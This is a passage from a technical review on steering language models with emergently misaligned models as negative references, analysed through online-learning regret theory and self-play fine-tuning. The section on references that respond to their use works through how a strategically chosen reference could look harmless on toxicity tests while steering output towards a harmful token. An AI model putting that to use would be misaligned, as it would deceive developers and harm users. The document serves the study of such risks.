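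A misaligned model therefore differs from the original in having both a stronger bad persona and a weaker assistant persona. Subtracting the misaligned model would suppress the bad persona and exaggerate the assistant persona. OpenAI describes answers as clear, neutral and practical when the assistant feature is strengthened, a style that might suit advice better than fiction.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) emphasizes the loss of good behaviour. In its examples, a model trained on insecure code gave harmful text a high probability, similar to that given by the same family's base model before alignment training. The aligned model gave it a much lower probability. If misalignment is largely a return to that earlier state, the ordinary base model might partly substitute for a deliberately misaligned reference. This would fit the earlier finding that subtracting ordinary Llama 2 gave almost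 half of the improvement in truthfulness.

To find components shared by their three models, Haseeb and Tahir ranked attention heads by how strongly each one moved the original model's activations towards misalignment. Three heads were among the top five for all three models. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with the original model's and measured misaligned answers on nine prompts.

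| Training subject | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The researchers also moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one misaligned model to another. On fixed answers, the transferred outputs had 59% to 119% of the effect of the model's own. The medical model's outputs were the weakest substitute in the finance model, so the models are similar but not interchangeable. All three came from the same original model and were trained on bad advice from the same source, so a shared circuit in them doesn't show that models from other families would share one.

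*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that removing a direction derived from one misaligned model could also realign models trained on different bad data. Vetter and colleagues found related features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting such features returned misaligned models almost to normal.

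In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, adding the persona directions to the original model's activations caused up to 45% of its answers to be misaligned, with no fine-tuning. A developer could in principle create a reference by running the target a second time with these directions added. The reference would then change along with the target, although an update to the target might also change which directions work.

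There is some evidence that directions still work after a model is changed. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) built a vector for honesty from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice. Misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%. Steering with the old vector cut them to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method, which at best undid about half of the increase.

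Drake and Eberstadt's results are a reason for caution. When they moved a misalignment direction into a model that shared only its pretraining with the source, just 2.8% of answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction. They also replicated their finding that steering away from the persona during bad training makes misalignment worse, with three training seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model, where misalignment rose from about 19% to 28%. A shared direction therefore doesn't guarantee that pushing against it will help.

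A replacement reference also needs a new contrast strength, α. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) subtracts fine-tuned models from their base model to bring back failures that fine-tuning had suppressed. The same α changes the logits differently for each fine-tuned model. Across six fine-tuned models, failure rates matched much more closely when the researchers compared steered models at the same distance from the base model's distribution. Someone replacing a reference could adjust α to keep that distance roughly constant.

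### Use as an anti-expert

No published study appears to have subtracted an emergently misaligned model's predictions from a target model's while either model was repeatedly retrained. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) describes the closest method, SafeInfer, which fine-tunes a model from the target's family on harmful answers to harmful questions and uses its predictions to make the target safer during generation. That model learns the unwanted behaviour directly, so SafeInfer resembles the toxic anti-experts and doesn't test whether a model that became broadly misaligned from narrow data makes a useful reference.

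The missing experiment would require fairly few resources, because the model organisms already exist and several are public. Researchers could use the same misaligned model to steer successive versions of a target, then repeat the test after updating the misaligned model on ordinary chat data. At each stage, they would need to measure ΔS on answers written by the target, with and without cues from the bad training data, and compare the steering effect with that of a harmlessly fine-tuned model.

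## What online-learning theory says about references that change

A misaligned model that has reverted to good behaviour can still be useful to a learner that notices the change. The learner can stop pushing away from the model's answers, or start moving towards them. Online-learning theory gives guarantees about how much the learner loses before it adjusts. These guarantees hold for any sequence of events, even one chosen by an opponent, but they require the learner to find out the right answer after each prediction.

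### Rounds, weights and regret

In the standard problem, called prediction with expert advice, a learner makes T predictions with the help of n advisers. Papers on the subject call the advisers "experts", but they can be good or bad and have nothing to do with the well-behaved experts in DExperts. Robinson and Herbster (2021), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory*, describe each round in four steps:

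1. Every adviser makes a prediction, such as a probability for each possible outcome.
2. The learner combines these predictions, using a weight for each adviser.
3. The outcome becomes known.
4. The learner and all the advisers incur a loss, which is higher for worse predictions.

A common choice is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 nats, 0.5 gives 0.69 and 0.1 gives 2.30. The learner starts by giving every adviser equal weight. After each round, it multiplies each adviser's weight by the probability that the adviser gave to the outcome, then rescales the weights to sum to one.

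Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of whatever it is compared with. With this rule, the regret relative to the best single adviser is at most ln n, however many rounds there are. Koolen and de Rooij (2013) give a short proof in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*. The learner's probability for the whole sequence of outcomes is the average of the advisers' probabilities for it, so it is at least 1/n of the best adviser's. Taking negative logarithms turns these probabilities into losses and shows that the learner's total loss is at most ln n more than the best adviser's. With 1,000 advisers, the bound is about 6.9 nats.

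The proof assumes nothing about how the advisers work. Koolen and de Rooij point out that the advisers may learn from their mistakes, perform badly at times, or even work together against the learner.

### Using an adviser that is usually wrong

Suppose an adviser answers yes-or-no questions and is wrong 90% of the time. The rule above would soon reduce its weight to almost nothing, which wastes information. We can avoid this by adding a second adviser that swaps the first one's probabilities for "yes" and "no" and is therefore right 90% of the time.

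The learner can do this for every adviser without knowing which ones are bad. The pool doubles from n to 2n, which raises the bound from ln n to ln n + ln 2. Being able to use any consistently wrong adviser therefore adds about 0.69 nats to the bound for the whole game.

This works so well because there are only two outcomes, and rejecting one identifies the other. A language model has many tokens to choose from, so rejecting one barely narrows down which is right. There are also many ways to invert a full set of probabilities, and they lead to different predictions.

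A developer could use the steering formulas to create one family of inversions by adding the same target to the pool at seven contrast strengths, from α = −1 to α = 2 in steps of 0.5. When the method uses a reference without an expert, α = −1 returns the reference's own probabilities, α = 0 returns the unsteered target, and positive values push away from the reference. The learner's total log loss would be at most ln 7, or about 1.9 nats, above that of the best of the seven.

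The guarantee is relative to the best adviser, so a learner with low regret can still perform poorly if no adviser does well, as Mohri and Yang (2017) warn in *Online Learning with Automata-based Expert Sequences*. If a reference has become uninformative, neither trusting it nor inverting it helps. The pool should include the unsteered target so that the learner can ignore the reference.

### How Fixed Share recovers from a change

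The simple rule works badly when the best adviser changes. In the earlier four-token example, subtracting the bad reference raised the helpful token's probability from 0.40 to 0.73, but subtracting the reverted reference lowered it to 0.14.

Suppose the pool contains the steered and unsteered versions of this target, and the helpful token is right in every round. After 100 rounds with the bad reference, the steered version's weight is about 10²⁶ times the unsteered version's. If the reference then reverts, the unsteered version takes almost 60 more rounds to overtake the steered one.

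Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, solved this problem with an algorithm called Fixed Share. It adds one step to the simple rule, as is easiest to see in the form used by Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*:

1. Predict with the weighted average of the advisers' predictions.
2. Observe the outcome and calculate each adviser's loss.
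3. Reduce the weights of advisers with high losses, as before.
4. Take a small fraction s of each adviser's weight and divide it equally among the other advisers.

The last step stops any weight from falling close to zero. With s = 1%, the unsteered target in the example overtakes the steered one after four rounds instead of almost 60.

Because of this, the learner can compete with the best sequence of advisers, which may switch from one adviser to another k times. For log loss and s = k/(T − 1), the original algorithm's regret is at most

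ln n + k ln(n − 1) + (T − 1) · H(k/(T − 1))

where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The three terms are the costs of finding the first adviser, finding the new adviser at each switch, and finding out when the switches happen.

### Two advisers: trust the reference or invert it

Now suppose that a reference answers yes-or-no questions and the pool has just two advisers. One trusts the reference and the other inverts it. Since there is only one adviser to switch to, the middle term is zero. Over 10,001 rounds, the formula gives these limits:

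| Times the reference changes sides | Share rate s | Largest extra loss | Extra loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 nats | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 80 nats | 0.008 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 3,250 nats | 0.33 |

A learner that ignores the reference and gives each answer a probability of one half loses ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, per round. Over 10,000 rounds, that adds up to about 6,930 nats.

Suppose exactly one of the two advisers is right in each round, and both are completely certain. After each round, all the weight goes to the adviser that was right, and sharing then moves a fraction s to the other. With s = 0.1, the learner gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 in the 9,000 rounds when the same adviser is right as in the round before, and 0.1 in the 1,000 rounds when the reference changes and the other adviser becomes right. The losses are about 950 and 2,300 nats, plus 0.7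 for the first round. In this case the learner's loss equals the bound.

The learner can tolerate fewer switches when the reference is less reliable. Suppose whichever adviser is currently better is right 90% of the time and gives its answer a probability of 0.9. Even the best sequence of advisers then loses about 3,250 nats. The limit on the learner's loss is about 3,330 nats with 10 switches, which is far better than guessing, but 6,500 nats with 1,000 switches, which is hardly better.

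The learner also needs a suitable share rate. If it uses the rate for 10 switches and the reference changes sides 1,000 times, the limit rises from 3,250 to about 6,920 nats, almost the same as the loss from guessing. Using the rate for 1,000 switches when there are only 10 does much less harm, raising the limit from 80 to about 1,080 nats. Koolen and de Rooij describe variants that learn the rate from the data or gradually lower it, so the developer doesn't have to guess it.

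Adding a third adviser that ignores the reference lets the learner handle a reference that becomes useless as well as one that reverses. With 10 switches, this raises the limit only from 80 to 87 nats.

### References that return to an earlier state

A reference may return to earlier behavior instead of changing into something new each time. In the retraining experiments by Rao and colleagues, for example, a model became misaligned, then aligned, then misaligned again. A learner that remembers which advisers used to work could recover faster.

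In 2000, Yoav Freund asked how much such a memory could help. In his problem, the best sequence switches k times, but only among a small group of m advisers from a much larger pool. Memory makes no difference if the pool contains only "trust" and "invert", but it could matter for a developer with thousands of possible advisers, such as saved reference models combined with different prompts and contrast strengths.

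*Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors* (Bousquet and Warmuth, 2002) gave the first efficient solution. Its algorithm stores the weights from every past round. After each update, it mixes the current weights with a small amount of the old ones, giving more recent rounds a larger share. An adviser that once did well had a large weight in some of those rounds, so it keeps enough weight to recover quickly.

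The ideal extra loss is the logarithm of the number of possible schedules, since the learner has to find out which one applies. Bousquet and Warmuth's algorithm comes close to this. Identifying the small group adds loss only once, and finding the right one of its m members adds only about ln m at each switch. But the algorithm incurs twice the ideal loss for the timing of the switches, because one adviser has to lose weight while another regains it.

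Robinson and Herbster compare the bounds for 500,000 advisers, 4,000 rounds and 40 switches. With a recurring group of four advisers, the formulas give these limits for log loss:

| Method | Largest extra loss |
|---|---|
| Fixed Share, without memory | 762 nats |
| Bousquet and Warmuth's method (2002) | 594 nats |
| Best bound before 2021 | 541 nats |
| Theoretical ideal | 316 nats |

Under earlier bounds, the advantage of memory disappears as the recurring group grows. With 20 advisers, the best of these bounds is 772 nats, slightly worse than Fixed Share's. Robinson and Herbster improved on this with an algorithm that avoids the double penalty the first time it uses each adviser. In this setting, their bound is lower than Fixed Share's for every group size from 2 to 40.

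In *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization*, Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan (2026) studied learners that choose from a continuous range, such as the possible values of a steering vector, instead of a list of advisers. Their results apply to a common class of curved loss functions. A learner with unlimited computing time can cover the range with a fine grid and treat each point as an adviser. Its regret then grows roughly as md + k, where d is the number of dimensions. But the number of grid points can grow exponentially with d, and the best known efficient algorithm has regret of roughly dk.

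They show that efficient algorithms can't close this gap completely. Even when the best choice only alternates between two points, the regret of any efficient algorithm must grow at least about as fast as k√d. The proof relies on an unproven conjecture about how hard it is to detect a hidden, fully connected group in a random network.

For a vector with 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 switches, ignoring constants and logarithms, the three expressions are about 9,000 for unlimited computing, 64,000 for the lower limit on efficient algorithms and 4 million for the best known efficient algorithm. With unlimited computing, the learner has to find each of the two vectors only once. The best known efficient algorithm searches the whole space again after each change, even when the best vector is one it has used before. If the developer already has a short list of saved vectors, the learner can avoid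 this problem by treating them as ordinary advisers. A single contrast strength also avoids it, because it has only one dimension.

### Adding each retrained version to the pool

The methods so far need a list of all the advisers at the start, which a developer who retrains a reference every few months doesn't have. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (Mourtada and Maillard, 2017) lets new advisers join during the game.

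One of their techniques is to treat an adviser that has not yet arrived as if it had always agreed with the learner. The adviser then has the same past losses as the learner, so the rounds it missed neither help nor hurt it. The technique doesn't require the number of advisers or their arrival times in advance.

Suppose a retrained version and its inversion join in round 5,001 of 10,001. Under log loss, the learner's regret relative to either of them over the remaining rounds is at most about 11.5 nats. Adding more versions later does not weaken this guarantee, so an older reference remains useful if it outperforms its successors.

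The regret bound is larger for a sequence of retrained versions. An initial reference and ten later ones, each added with its inversion, make 22 advisers. If the best adviser changes only when a new version arrives, and always to one of the two new advisers, the regret is at most about 109 nats. If five of the ten changes go back to older advisers instead, the bound is about 164 nats. Fixed Share's bound would be 113 nats if all 22 advisers were available from the start and the learner knew the number of switches.

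These guarantees are a reason to keep old references. A small model takes little storage, and the learner can give an old one weight again if a newer version loses its fault. But running every stored version at each step could take a lot of compute, which the regret doesn't include.

### Slow and continuous drift

A reference could also change gradually, becoming slightly less useful with every round of training, with no clear switching point. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues extended the analysis of Fixed Share to partial changes. If the best mixture of two advisers moves from 70% and 30% to 60% and 40%, that counts as a tenth of a switch. Ten such moves add about as much to the regret bound as one complete switch.

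Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, asked how fast a hidden rule can change before a learner can no longer keep up. The rule labels each example 0 or 1 and may change slightly after each round. For a negative reference, the label might indicate whether the reference's preferred answer to a prompt is the wrong one. The drift rate Δ is the largest probability that the old and new rules give different labels to a random example.

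Their algorithm ignores everything except the most recent examples and chooses the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them. Let ε be the highest acceptable probability of a mistake, and V the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the possible rules are. The algorithm meets this target if

Δ ≤ C · ε² / (V ln(1/ε))

where C is a constant. Ignoring the logarithm, the formula has a simple explanation. The learner needs about V/ε examples to identify a good rule. While it collects them, the rule can change by about ΔV/ε, and this has to stay below ε.

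Higher accuracy therefore requires much slower drift. Reducing the acceptable error from 10% to 5% cuts the tolerable drift rate to about a fifth. A better algorithm can't help much. For two common types of rule, Helmbold and Long prove that no algorithm can tolerate drift faster than a constant times ε²/V, even with unlimited computing power.

The result assumes that there are only two labels and that the examples come from a fixed distribution. The sequence of rules must be set before the game starts, so it can't depend on what the learner does. The learner must find out the true label after every round.

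Learning with drifting distributions is harder when the mix of examples can change too, as it would if users started asking about new subjects. *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* cites later work proving that the best achievable error is then proportional to the cube root of VΔ, so the tolerable drift is proportional to ε³/V instead of ε²/V. For an error of 10%, the tolerable drift is about ten times slower, ignoring constants and logarithms.

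### When the learner doesn't find out the right answer

All these guarantees depend on feedback. In the switching problems, the learner sees every adviser's loss after each round, and in the drift problem it sees the correct label. Without this information, it can't update its weights or tell whether the reference has improved, reversed or stayed the same.

For some tasks, a program can provide feedback by running tests on code or comparing a calculation with a known result. The learner can then calculate every adviser's loss from its stored prediction, even for advisers that currently have almost no weight. But people may be unable to judge a long technical argument or advice whose consequences appear years later. The theory gives no guarantee in such cases, which are also where a reliable negative reference would be most valuable.

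Human ratings can also provide less feedback than the theorems require. If a person rates only the steered model's answer, the developer doesn't learn how good the unsteered answer would have been.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) tests what happens when feedback is late, wrong or incomplete. Its system classifies images or passes them to a human annotator whose accuracy changes over time. The system gets feedback on whether the annotator was right only for the images it passes on. Most of the experiments used simulated annotators, but three of these followed accuracy curves measured from real people labelling everyday images.

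For the annotator with the largest improvement, a system that ignored time was 90.4% accurate. A network that had learned the annotator's typical pattern over a session reached 93.3% without any feedback. Immediate feedback added another 0.36 percentage points. The researchers then made the feedback worse:

| Feedback on the annotator's answers | Gain over no feedback |
|---|---|
| Immediate and correct | 0.36 points |
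| Delivered only every 5 images | 0.30 points |
| Delivered only every 10 images | 0.15 points |
| 30% of results reversed | 0.27 points |
| Only a quarter of results revealed | 0.25 points |

Late feedback did more damage than frequent errors. Mou and colleagues explain that the network can average out occasional wrong results, whereas late results describe an annotator whose accuracy has since changed. But the evidence is thin, because the 0.36-point gain has a standard error of 0.21 points, and feedback never added more than 0.05 points for the other two annotators.

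Feedback helped more when the annotators departed from their usual pattern. When the researchers temporarily lowered the annotators' accuracy by 15 percentage points, the gain from feedback during the drop was 0.58, 0.39 and 0.20 points for the three annotators, compared with 0.37, 0.03 and 0.05 without the drop.

A negative reference is unlikely to vary over the day as a tired person does, but its developer usually knows when someone retrains it. Testing the reference right after each update would avoid waiting for the weights to adjust. If the results on old annotators carry over, frequent rough checks may be better than an accurate audit that arrives months late.

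The experiments also point to a problem with no longer consulting an annotator. The system gets no more results from that person, so it can't notice a recovery. Mou and colleagues suggest consulting the annotator occasionally just to collect feedback. A developer who has stopped using a reference could likewise keep testing it on questions with known answers.

### Which steps are analogy

The theorems apply directly to one kind of use, in which a reference compares two answers, the learner predicts which is better, and a reliable check then shows whether the prediction was right. "Trust the reference" and "invert the reference" are then ordinary advisers, and the limits of 0.7, 80 and 3,250 nats hold as stated.

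**These guarantees apply to a steered language model only by analogy.** The clearest difference is that the theorems are about a learner that averages its advisers' probabilities, so it never gives a token a higher probability than the highest any adviser gives it. Steering divides by the reference's probabilities and has no such limit. In the earlier example, it raised a nonsense token to 0.55, though the target gave it 0.05 and the reference 0.001.

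A developer could avoid this mismatch by treating each steered distribution as an adviser and averaging them, as with the seven contrast strengths. The bound would then hold exactly for log loss on a fixed text. But low log loss means the model predicts the text well. It indicates good behaviour only if the text is an example of good behaviour, and even then a helpful answer in different words would not improve the score.

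Applying weights learned on checked questions to unchecked ones requires another assumption, that the same weights suit both. A learner can find the right weights on mathematics problems with known answers, but no theorem guarantees that they will also be right for medical advice. The experiments on cues give a reason to doubt this assumption, since misaligned models can behave well on standard questions and badly on those that resemble their training data.

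Generated text also affects what happens next. The theorems compare the learner and its advisers on the same sequence of outcomes, but a different first sentence would have led to a different conversation. The comparison is even harder if the reference depends on the learner's earlier choices.

Finally, regret adds up losses over many rounds, so a small total can include a few serious mistakes. In the example with 10 switches and completely certain advisers, most of the 80 nats come from the 10 rounds in which the reference changes sides. In each, the learner gives the right answer a probability of only 0.001. A total of 80 nats over 10,001 rounds is a good average, but even one of those 10 mistakes could be unacceptable if it concerned a dangerous drug dose.

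## References that respond to how they are used

A learner that checks its advisers after every round can recover when one of them changes, but recovery is harder when the adviser changes in response to how the learner uses its advice. An adaptive reference is this kind of adviser, and the steering formula gives it a lot of power.

### How much a reference could control

The calculation below follows from the steering formula and does not come from a published paper. When a method subtracts only an anti-expert, the steered distribution Q is proportional to P^(1+α)/(P⁻)^α. Suppose the reference can work out the target's probabilities P and the contrast strength α. Solving for P⁻ shows what it has to predict to produce a chosen Q:

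P⁻ ∝ (P^(1+α) / Q)^(1/α)

This works for any Q that gives nonzero probability to every token the method allows. The reference therefore completely controls which of those tokens comes next.

In the earlier four-token example with α = 1, suppose the reference is meant to make the system choose the harmful token 90% of the time and split the other 10% among the remaining tokens in the target's proportions.

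| Probabilities | Helpful | Harmful | Bland | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Reference | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Steered output | 0.057 | 0.900 | 0.036 | 0.007 |

The reference gives the harmful token only 2% probability, so it looks much better behaved than the target. But subtracting its predictions makes the output harmful.

Rough knowledge of α and the target's probabilities is enough. If the reference is built for α = 1 and the developer uses 0.5, the harmful token still gets 66% of the probability. If the developer uses 2, it gets more than 99%. If the reference's estimates of the target's probabilities are each off by up to 10%, the harmful token still gets at least about 86%.

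A fixed expert makes an accidental reversion milder, but it doesn't prevent this kind of control. With an expert, the controlling reference is proportional to P⁺ · (P/Q)^(1/α). For the well-behaved expert in the earlier example, the reference has to lower the harmful token's probability to 0.5% instead of 2%.

Checking that the reference is still bad doesn't rule out manipulation either. In the earlier example, the reference gave the harmful token 70% probability but still pushed the steered output towards nonsense by giving nonsense almost none. A strategic reference could show up as toxic on every toxicity test and still steer the output through some other token.

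Subtraction therefore needs a reference that does not choose its badness strategically. Two safeguards limit the damage if this assumption fails.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for the plausibility constraint that depends only on the target's probabilities, so the reference can't loosen it. But the constraint applies to one token at a time. With β = 0.1, the reference can shift each choice to a token up to ten times less likely than the target's most likely one. Over 20 tokens those factors can multiply to 10²⁰, so tokens that each meet the constraint can form an answer that the target would almost never write.

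The other safeguard is to freeze the reference's weights. It then can't learn from how a developer uses it, and the developer can replay any conversation to see what the reference contributed. The reference can still react to clues in the text, including the steered output so far. Even a stored file of rejected answers carries a similar risk, because the model that wrote them might have recognised their purpose at the time.

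### Opponents that remember

The regret guarantees for changing advisers still hold if the advisers react to the learner, but they are less meaningful. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) explain why in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. Ordinary regret compares the learner's loss with what it would have lost by choosing differently in each round, assuming the opponent behaved the same way, but an opponent that reacts would have behaved differently.

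Arora and colleagues define policy regret to correct this. It is the learner's loss minus the loss it would have had if it had made the best fixed choice in every round and the opponent had reacted to that choice.

They prove that no learner can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent with unlimited memory. Suppose a learner can either trust a reference or invert it, and inverts it in the first round with probability one half. Neither choice incurs a loss in that round. If the learner inverted the reference, it loses 1 in every later round whatever it does. Otherwise it never loses anything. Over 10,001 rounds its expected loss is 5,000, while always trusting the reference would have led to no loss. Ordinary regret is zero because both choices have the same loss in each round. A learner that begins by trusting the reference faces the same problem with an opponent that punishes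 trust.

The theorem doesn't depend on punishing a single early move forever. Arora and colleagues also describe an opponent that copies the calculations of EXP3, a standard algorithm for learners that see only the loss of the option they choose, and sets each option's loss in each round equal to the probability that EXP3 gives it. EXP3's loss then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the loss from any fixed option grows more slowly.

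Learning becomes possible again if the opponent reacts only to the last m moves. The learner repeats each choice for a batch of rounds, so that earlier choices stop affecting the opponent, and then updates on the batch's average loss. For two options and 10,000 rounds, EXP3's guarantee and the paper's formula limit policy regret to about 1,900 when m = 1 and 4,100 when m = 10, using the best batch size in each case. At m = 100 the limit is about 9,000, which guarantees little because the largest possible loss is 10,000.

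These results give a practical reason to clear a reference's context between conversations. If each conversation counts as one round, a frozen reference that starts each one with an empty context has no memory of earlier rounds. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) calls this a 0-memory-bounded adversary, and ordinary regret is meaningful against it. Retraining the reference on transcripts of steered conversations would give it a memory with no obvious limit.

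### An adviser that wants the learner to fail

Policy regret covers opponents that can control every loss. A bad adviser has less power, because the learner can also listen to other advisers. Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction*, study a learner with two advisers. One is honest and is right with probability μ in each round, independently of everything else. The other knows the right answer, the honest adviser's accuracy and the whole history, and tries to maximise the learner's loss.

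The learner predicts with the weighted average of an honest adviser and a malicious one, and multiplies an adviser's weight by a fixed factor after each mistake. *Toward Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System* (2020) analysed this learner against malicious advisers that plan all their lies in advance and against ones that react. A malicious adviser that plans in advance gains nothing over a long game, because the learner's average loss approaches the honest adviser's, 1 − μ.

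Reacting does help the malicious adviser. Suppose the honest adviser is right with probability μ = 0.9 and each mistake halves an adviser's weight before rescaling. The malicious adviser lies whenever its share of the weight is one half. If the honest adviser is right that round, the liar's share drops to one third. It then tells the truth until a mistake by the honest adviser brings its share back to one half. By Bayraktar and colleagues' formula, this strategy raises the learner's average loss from 0.10 to 0.115. They prove that no strategy can raise the loss above 1 − μ², or 0.19.

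The learner can defend itself by reacting less to each mistake as the game goes on. With the paper's schedule, its expected loss over N rounds exceeds the honest adviser's by at most about 1.2√N. For 10,000 rounds, this limit is 118, or about 0.01 per round, and the per-round limit keeps falling as N grows.

This defence conflicts with the need to detect drift. By round 10,000, an adviser must make about 98 mistakes before its weight falls tenfold relative to one that made none, compared with four under the fixed rule. A learner that reacts this slowly would also be slow to detect that someone had retrained an honest reference, which is the problem that Fixed Share solves.

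The theorem also requires an honest adviser. For a steered model, the unsteered target could be that adviser, provided a reliable check shows which predictions were right. The learner would then do almost as well in the long run as the target alone, but the theorem doesn't guarantee any benefit from the reference.

### An adviser that wants influence

An adviser may distort its advice without wanting the learner to fail. In *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) consider advisers that only want to increase their own weight in the next round. Each has a private belief about the probability of a yes-or-no event and can report a different probability.

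An adviser scored by absolute loss, the distance between its report and the outcome, minimises its expected loss by reporting 100% when it believes an event is 60% likely. Roughgarden and Schrijvers showed in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (2017) that such exaggeration can hide which outcome the advisers' combined beliefs favour. Squared loss removes the incentive to exaggerate if advisers care only about their own loss.

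But an adviser's influence depends on its share of the total weight, and therefore on how badly the others do. Freeman and colleagues give an example in which one adviser believes an event is 50% likely and all the others report 0%. If the event happens, the others lose weight, so the first adviser's remaining weight is a larger share of the total. It therefore gains by reporting more than 50%. With three advisers and a learning rate of 0.5, its best report is about 53%.

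Their alternative, Weighted-Score Update, compares each adviser's loss with the weighted average loss and changes that adviser's share in proportion to the difference. Honest reporting then maximises an adviser's expected share in the next round. For K advisers and T rounds, the learner's regret is at most 2√(T ln K), or about 167 for two advisers and 10,000 rounds. On forecasts of American football games, the learner's regret was almost the same as that of a standard algorithm given the same reports.

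The guarantee is much weaker when the learner sees only one adviser's prediction per round. The limit for 10,000 rounds is then about 2,600, and *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) reports that tuning cannot improve the algorithm's worst-case growth rate of T^(2/3).

Advisers that plan more than one round ahead are harder to keep honest. For such advisers, Freeman and colleagues hold a lottery each round that favours accurate advisers, then follow whichever adviser has won most often. They prove that honesty is an adviser's best strategy under this method. They do not prove that the method's regret stays low, although regret per round fell in their experiments. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) takes up this problem.

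The incentive to misreport may be small in practice. According to *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023), under one standard algorithm an expert's best report is always within a constant times 1/√T of its true belief, where T is the number of rounds. For 10,000 rounds, 1/√T is 0.01.

These methods all reward accuracy with influence, which works only if influence is the reference's goal. None of them restrains a reference that is trying to produce a particular final text, because it could accept a lower weight in many rounds to gain control in a round that matters more to its goal.

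### Using the target's previous copy

Some training methods use a negative reference that changes with the target by design. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), in which the reference is the target's previous copy. That copy answers prompts from a dataset that contains good answers. SPIN trains a new copy to prefer the dataset's answers to the previous copy's, and the new copy then becomes the reference for the next round.

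If training reaches its optimum, the new model is proportional to

P · (P_data / P)^α

P is the previous copy, P_data is the distribution of the dataset's answers, and α = 1/κ, as in DPO. This is the expert and anti-expert formula, with the dataset as the expert and the target as its own anti-expert. Apart from rescaling, each round multiplies the log-probability gap between model and data by 1 − α, so the gap halves each round when α = 0.5.

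SPIN's push disappears once the model matches the data, because the reference is then no longer worse than the dataset. Training on pairs written by two fixed models has no such stopping point.

Chen, Deng and colleagues tested SPIN on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been fine-tuned on the same dataset. Its average on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds, with the gain per round shrinking from 2.66 points to 0.19. Another pass of ordinary fine-tuning instead lowered the average from 58.14 to 57.23, so the old copy's answers contributed to the improvement.

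The shrinking gains are only partial evidence that the signal was fading, because the researchers also cut the learning rate to a fifth of its previous value after the second round. In the last round they also raised κ from 0.1 to 5, which discourages large changes. At κ = 0.1, α is 10, and training to the optimum would overshoot the data badly, but short training presumably prevented that.

Refreshing the reference still helped, since training for longer on the first round's answers never matched generating new ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same with their own method in *SPACE*. A fixed set of bad answers can therefore become stale, even though a moving reference loses contrast.

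In the *SPACE* experiments on Mistral 7B, SPIN's average on ten benchmarks rose from 48.42 to a peak of 49.33 after three rounds, then fell to 48.57 after five. *SPACE* attributes this to SPIN's loss, which is the same for every possible model when the old copy's answer is identical to the dataset's, leaving training without a stable target.

That argument applies to identical answers. If the answers differ but come from the same distribution, SPIN's loss still penalises, on average, any change to the model. But with a limited number of pairs, the target can learn accidental differences between the two sets of answers, which could also explain the decline.

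SPACE avoids the problem without needing an older reference. It trains the model to classify each answer separately as real or generated, instead of comparing the two. Its average rose in every round and reached 52.43.

### Freezing an early copy

Another solution is to keep the first copy's answers as a permanent example of worse behaviour. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) train the target to rank the dataset's answer above the previous copy's answer, and the previous copy's answer above the first copy's. The second comparison still provides a useful training signal when the signal from the first has weakened. They also simplify the reward to the answer's log-probability under the current model.

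The table shows average scores on ten benchmarks. The starting model scored 38.6.

| Round | SPIN | New method without the first copy | New method with the first copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.1 | 39.8 | 39.8 |
| 2 | 39.8 | 39.5 | 42.6 |
| 3 | 41.1 | 41.6 | 42.8 |
| 4 | 40.9 | 41.6 | 43.2 |
| 5 | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.5 |

After five rounds, the new method beat SPIN by 2.9 points, and 1.7 of those points came from keeping the first copy. Almost half of the 1.7 points came from a single benchmark, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

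A similar problem affects self-rewarding models, which generate several answers, score them and train on their own best and worst. The worst answers improve along with the best. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank ninefold over four rounds with Llama 3.1 8B. They prove, under a smoothness assumption, that the DPO update vanishes as the model's internal representations of the two answers converge.

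Their method generates seven answers from the current model and seven from the first copy. It uses the first copy's worst answer as the rejected one only if that answer scores lower than the current model's worst, so the method does not depend on the first copy still being worse. A second step trains a temporary next version of the model and uses its best answer as the chosen one if it scores higher than the current model's best.

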